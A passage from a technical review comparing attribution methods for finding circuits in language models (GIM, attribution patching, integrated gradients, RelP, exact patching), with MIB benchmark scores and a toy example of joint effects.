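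This partly revises the comparison by Marks and colleagues, which found circuits of features to be far smaller than circuits of neurons. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier work of this kind treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as neurons, rather than the values the activation function produces. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching to those values made the circuits about 100 times smaller even with integrated gradients, and RelP closed the rest of the gap to SAE features.

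### Accurate estimates and faithful circuits

GIM estimated single heads' effects with a larger top-5 error than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang tested. On the GPT-2 name prompts, its error was 54.71%, three times that of attribution patching. But in a second comparison, over all heads of Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the typical error from 4.4% to 2.6%, so it may mainly distort the few largest effects.

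Edin and colleagues designed GIM for finding circuits and tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). In this benchmark, a method gives a score to every connection between components. MIB keeps the connections with the highest scores, replaces what passes through the others with values from a second prompt, and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains. It repeats this for circuits of many sizes and reports two numbers:

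- CPR ranks connections by signed score and measures how strongly the circuits favour the right answer. Higher is better, and a value above 1 is possible because a circuit can leave out connections that oppose the answer.
- CMD ranks them by absolute score and measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's. Lower is better.

GIM averaged a CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients along a joint path and 0.93 for first-order attribution. In three settings, MIB also includes results for exact patching of every connection. The table adds the five-step correction, which Zhang and Wang ran on the same public test set.

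| CPR | GPT-2, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order attribution | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Joint-path integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Five-step correction | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

Exact patching has no estimation error, but on Qwen2.5-0.5B it produced much worse circuits than GIM, and on the multiple-choice questions it did no better than first-order attribution. Estimating individual effects accurately is therefore not enough to find a good circuit.

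Exact patching of one input at a time can miss the inputs' joint effect. Take $\min(1,\, a + b)$ with $a = b = 1$, where patching sets an input to 0. Each input gets a score of 0, because the other keeps the output at 1. A circuit built from these scores leaves out both inputs, and its output falls to 0. Attribution along a path that changes both inputs together gives each a score of 0.5, and a circuit that keeps either one still outputs 1. Building a circuit removes most of the network at once, so the scores need to reflect what components do together.

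Greater accuracy can still help. The five-step correction scored better than first-order attribution and joint-path integrated gradients on both CPR and CMD in five of the six settings that Zhang and Wang tested. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the name prompts, where the correction's CPR was 2.15, compared with 3.29 for joint-path integrated gradients.

GIM's advantage is also limited to CPR. Its CMD was about the same as that of integrated gradients, so the two methods' circuits resemble the full model about equally closely. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM better distinguishes helpful connections from harmful ones, which matters only when connections are ranked by signed scores. Arora and colleagues report that RelP did best on MIB in their comparison, but Edin and colleagues did not include RelP in theirs.

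GIM also assumes that any change affects all the redundant attention scores in a head together, an assumption that Edin and colleagues acknowledge can be wrong. When it is wrong, GIM can give substantial credit to a feature whose removal would change almost nothing.
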